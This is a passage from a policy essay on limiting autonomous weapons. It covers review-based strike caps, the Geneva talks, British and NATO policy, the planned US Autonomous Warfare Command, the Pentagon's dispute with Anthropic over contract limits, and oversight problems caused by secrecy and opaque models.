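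Limits on the weapon itself don't help here, because the missiles that struck the school in Minab went where people had sent them. A cap on the number of strikes, based on how many targets staff have time to review, might do more. For example, if each review took half an hour, a headquarters with ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts could approve at most 240 targets a day. Inspectors could check compliance using staff rosters and strike records, without understanding the software. Directive 3000.09 contains no such cap, and a general who expected to lose without more strikes would resist one.

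If an overworked reviewer adds almost nothing, supporters of off-the-loop weapons can fairly argue that removing the reviewer does little extra harm. But that is also a reason to give the reviewer more time, and even a hurried approval leaves a record of who made the decision.

### When nobody can read the model

A ban on unpredictable weapons could cover almost every weapon that uses deep learning or almost none, depending on how a treaty defines "unpredictable". All deep learning models respond to some inputs in ways their builders did not expect. A treaty could set a maximum error rate, but trials can provide evidence of a low rate only for conditions like those tested. In the earlier example, snow that raised *q* tenfold would make the 10-square-kilometre search about as risky as the 100-square-kilometre one, and the commander might not know.

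Directive 3000.09 calls for technologies that the relevant staff can understand, audit and explain, but it qualifies this with the word "appropriate". It also requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change enough to take it outside what officials approved. Suppose an army retrains a drone's model every week to keep up with enemy camouflage. If every version needed a new review, which takes two approvals, senior officials would face 104 approvals a year for one drone. If no single update counted as a substantial change, the model could change completely within a year without any new review.

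Limits on time, area and the number of strikes require less understanding of the model than any other safeguard proposed so far. They reduce the harm from a bad classifier but don't make it more accurate, so they work best where there are few civilians to mistake for targets.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

Since 2014, countries have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly blocked proposals for a binding treaty in this way.

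On 21 November 2026, countries at UN talks agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains. The US had proposed a five-year discussion of optional guidelines, but in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations.

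In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Beatrice Fihn, founder of an international law group, describes the extension as "pushing the can down the road". That is a little harsh. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts had already agreed on elements of a text, and they can now start drafting. But a binding protocol would still need the consent of countries that oppose one, and it would bind only those that joined.

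Governments could also negotiate a ban outside the convention, as many did in the 1990s when they became frustrated with it and agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines. The US, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. In 2025, five NATO members that border Russia announced that they would leave it, which suggests that countries that fear invasion might also abandon a ban on autonomous weapons.

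### Would NATO armies drop the requirement?

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" when weapons identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to remove the person when necessary, because its enemies would not accept the same restrictions. in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Carns saw no conflict with official policy. He may be right, since "context-appropriate" could describe almost any arrangement.

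TecnoAndroid reports that the defence ministry began reviewing its rules in February because it considered them out of date. Semafor adds that other NATO countries are debating whether to relax similar limits. The official British position has not changed so far. In December a defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that humans must be involved when weapons detect, select and attack targets, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Britain also joined the Geneva consensus, although it had previously thought existing law was sufficient.

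Carns's argument has some force where survival depends on speed, as in missile defence. It is weaker for planned strikes on buildings, where a British officer can take an hour to check a map even if the enemy shows no restraint. A rule that distinguished between these cases would be more useful than one that applied the same adjective to both.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January.

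The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it and then notify Congress, but that the Senate would have to confirm its commander and some of the powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress.

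A single command could improve control by training operators to one standard and recording every service's failures in one place, so that the navy could learn from the army's accidents. But the mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap drones quickly and maintaining "persistent combat power", and does not mention human judgment.

The Pentagon sought about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group, according to CSIS, 240 times the $225 million the group started with. The same year's request would cut the budget of the Pentagon's office for operational testing by two-thirds, according to Liang. If Congress agreed to both, the office would have to test far more autonomous weapons with far fewer people.

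### Who may set the limits?

The companies that supply AI models have also tried to set limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic and labelled it a supply-chain risk.

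The government's best argument is that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how a country defends itself. A commander also needs to know that a supplier will not switch off a model during an operation. NSPM-11 therefore requires contracts that bar suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

One argument for Anthropic's position is that a company may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. Companies can also normally decline to sell a product for a particular use. US law has no general ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A contract was therefore one of the few limits the Pentagon could not change alone, though it was a weak limit if a competitor would sell without the same restriction.

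A government could forbid companies to disable a model after an army has come to depend on it, and still allow them to refuse in advance to supply it for some purposes. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain label by two votes to one in September 2026, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The firm also notes that a California court had found a parallel label to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Neither ruling settles what limits autonomous weapons should have. Congress could set those limits by passing something like the Senate bill, which would bind the Pentagon whoever supplied the model.

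### The double black box

Outsiders will struggle to tell whether any of these limits work. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the problem a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. She points out that governments already make national security decisions in secret, and that using AI adds a model that people cannot fully understand.

Secrecy and opacity are worse together than either is alone, because each blocks the usual remedy for the other. Outside researchers often deal with an opaque model by testing it on thousands of inputs, but they cannot test a classified one. Democracies usually deal with secrecy by letting a few trusted people, such as members of an intelligence committee, read the files and question officials. This access achieves much less if the file contains only a score of 87 out of 100 that the officials cannot explain.

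Secrecy can also hide problems from people inside the system. An analyst with clearance for the target may not have clearance for the model's training data. The clearance rules then prevent any one person from knowing enough to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The division that manages education on the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised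 posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The survey also relied on what officials said about their projects and did not measure how the systems behave.

Deeks has suggested elsewhere that technology companies can act as a check on secret programmes, because they see some of what the government does with their products. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this less likely, because other suppliers now know they may face similar treatment if they object.

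Congress could strengthen the checks without publishing military secrets. Evaluators with clearance could test a classified model on cases its developers had never seen, and report only the error rates. They could start with the Senate bill's log of failures and near misses. They would also need records of what happened after each strike, which some governments do not collect. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting.
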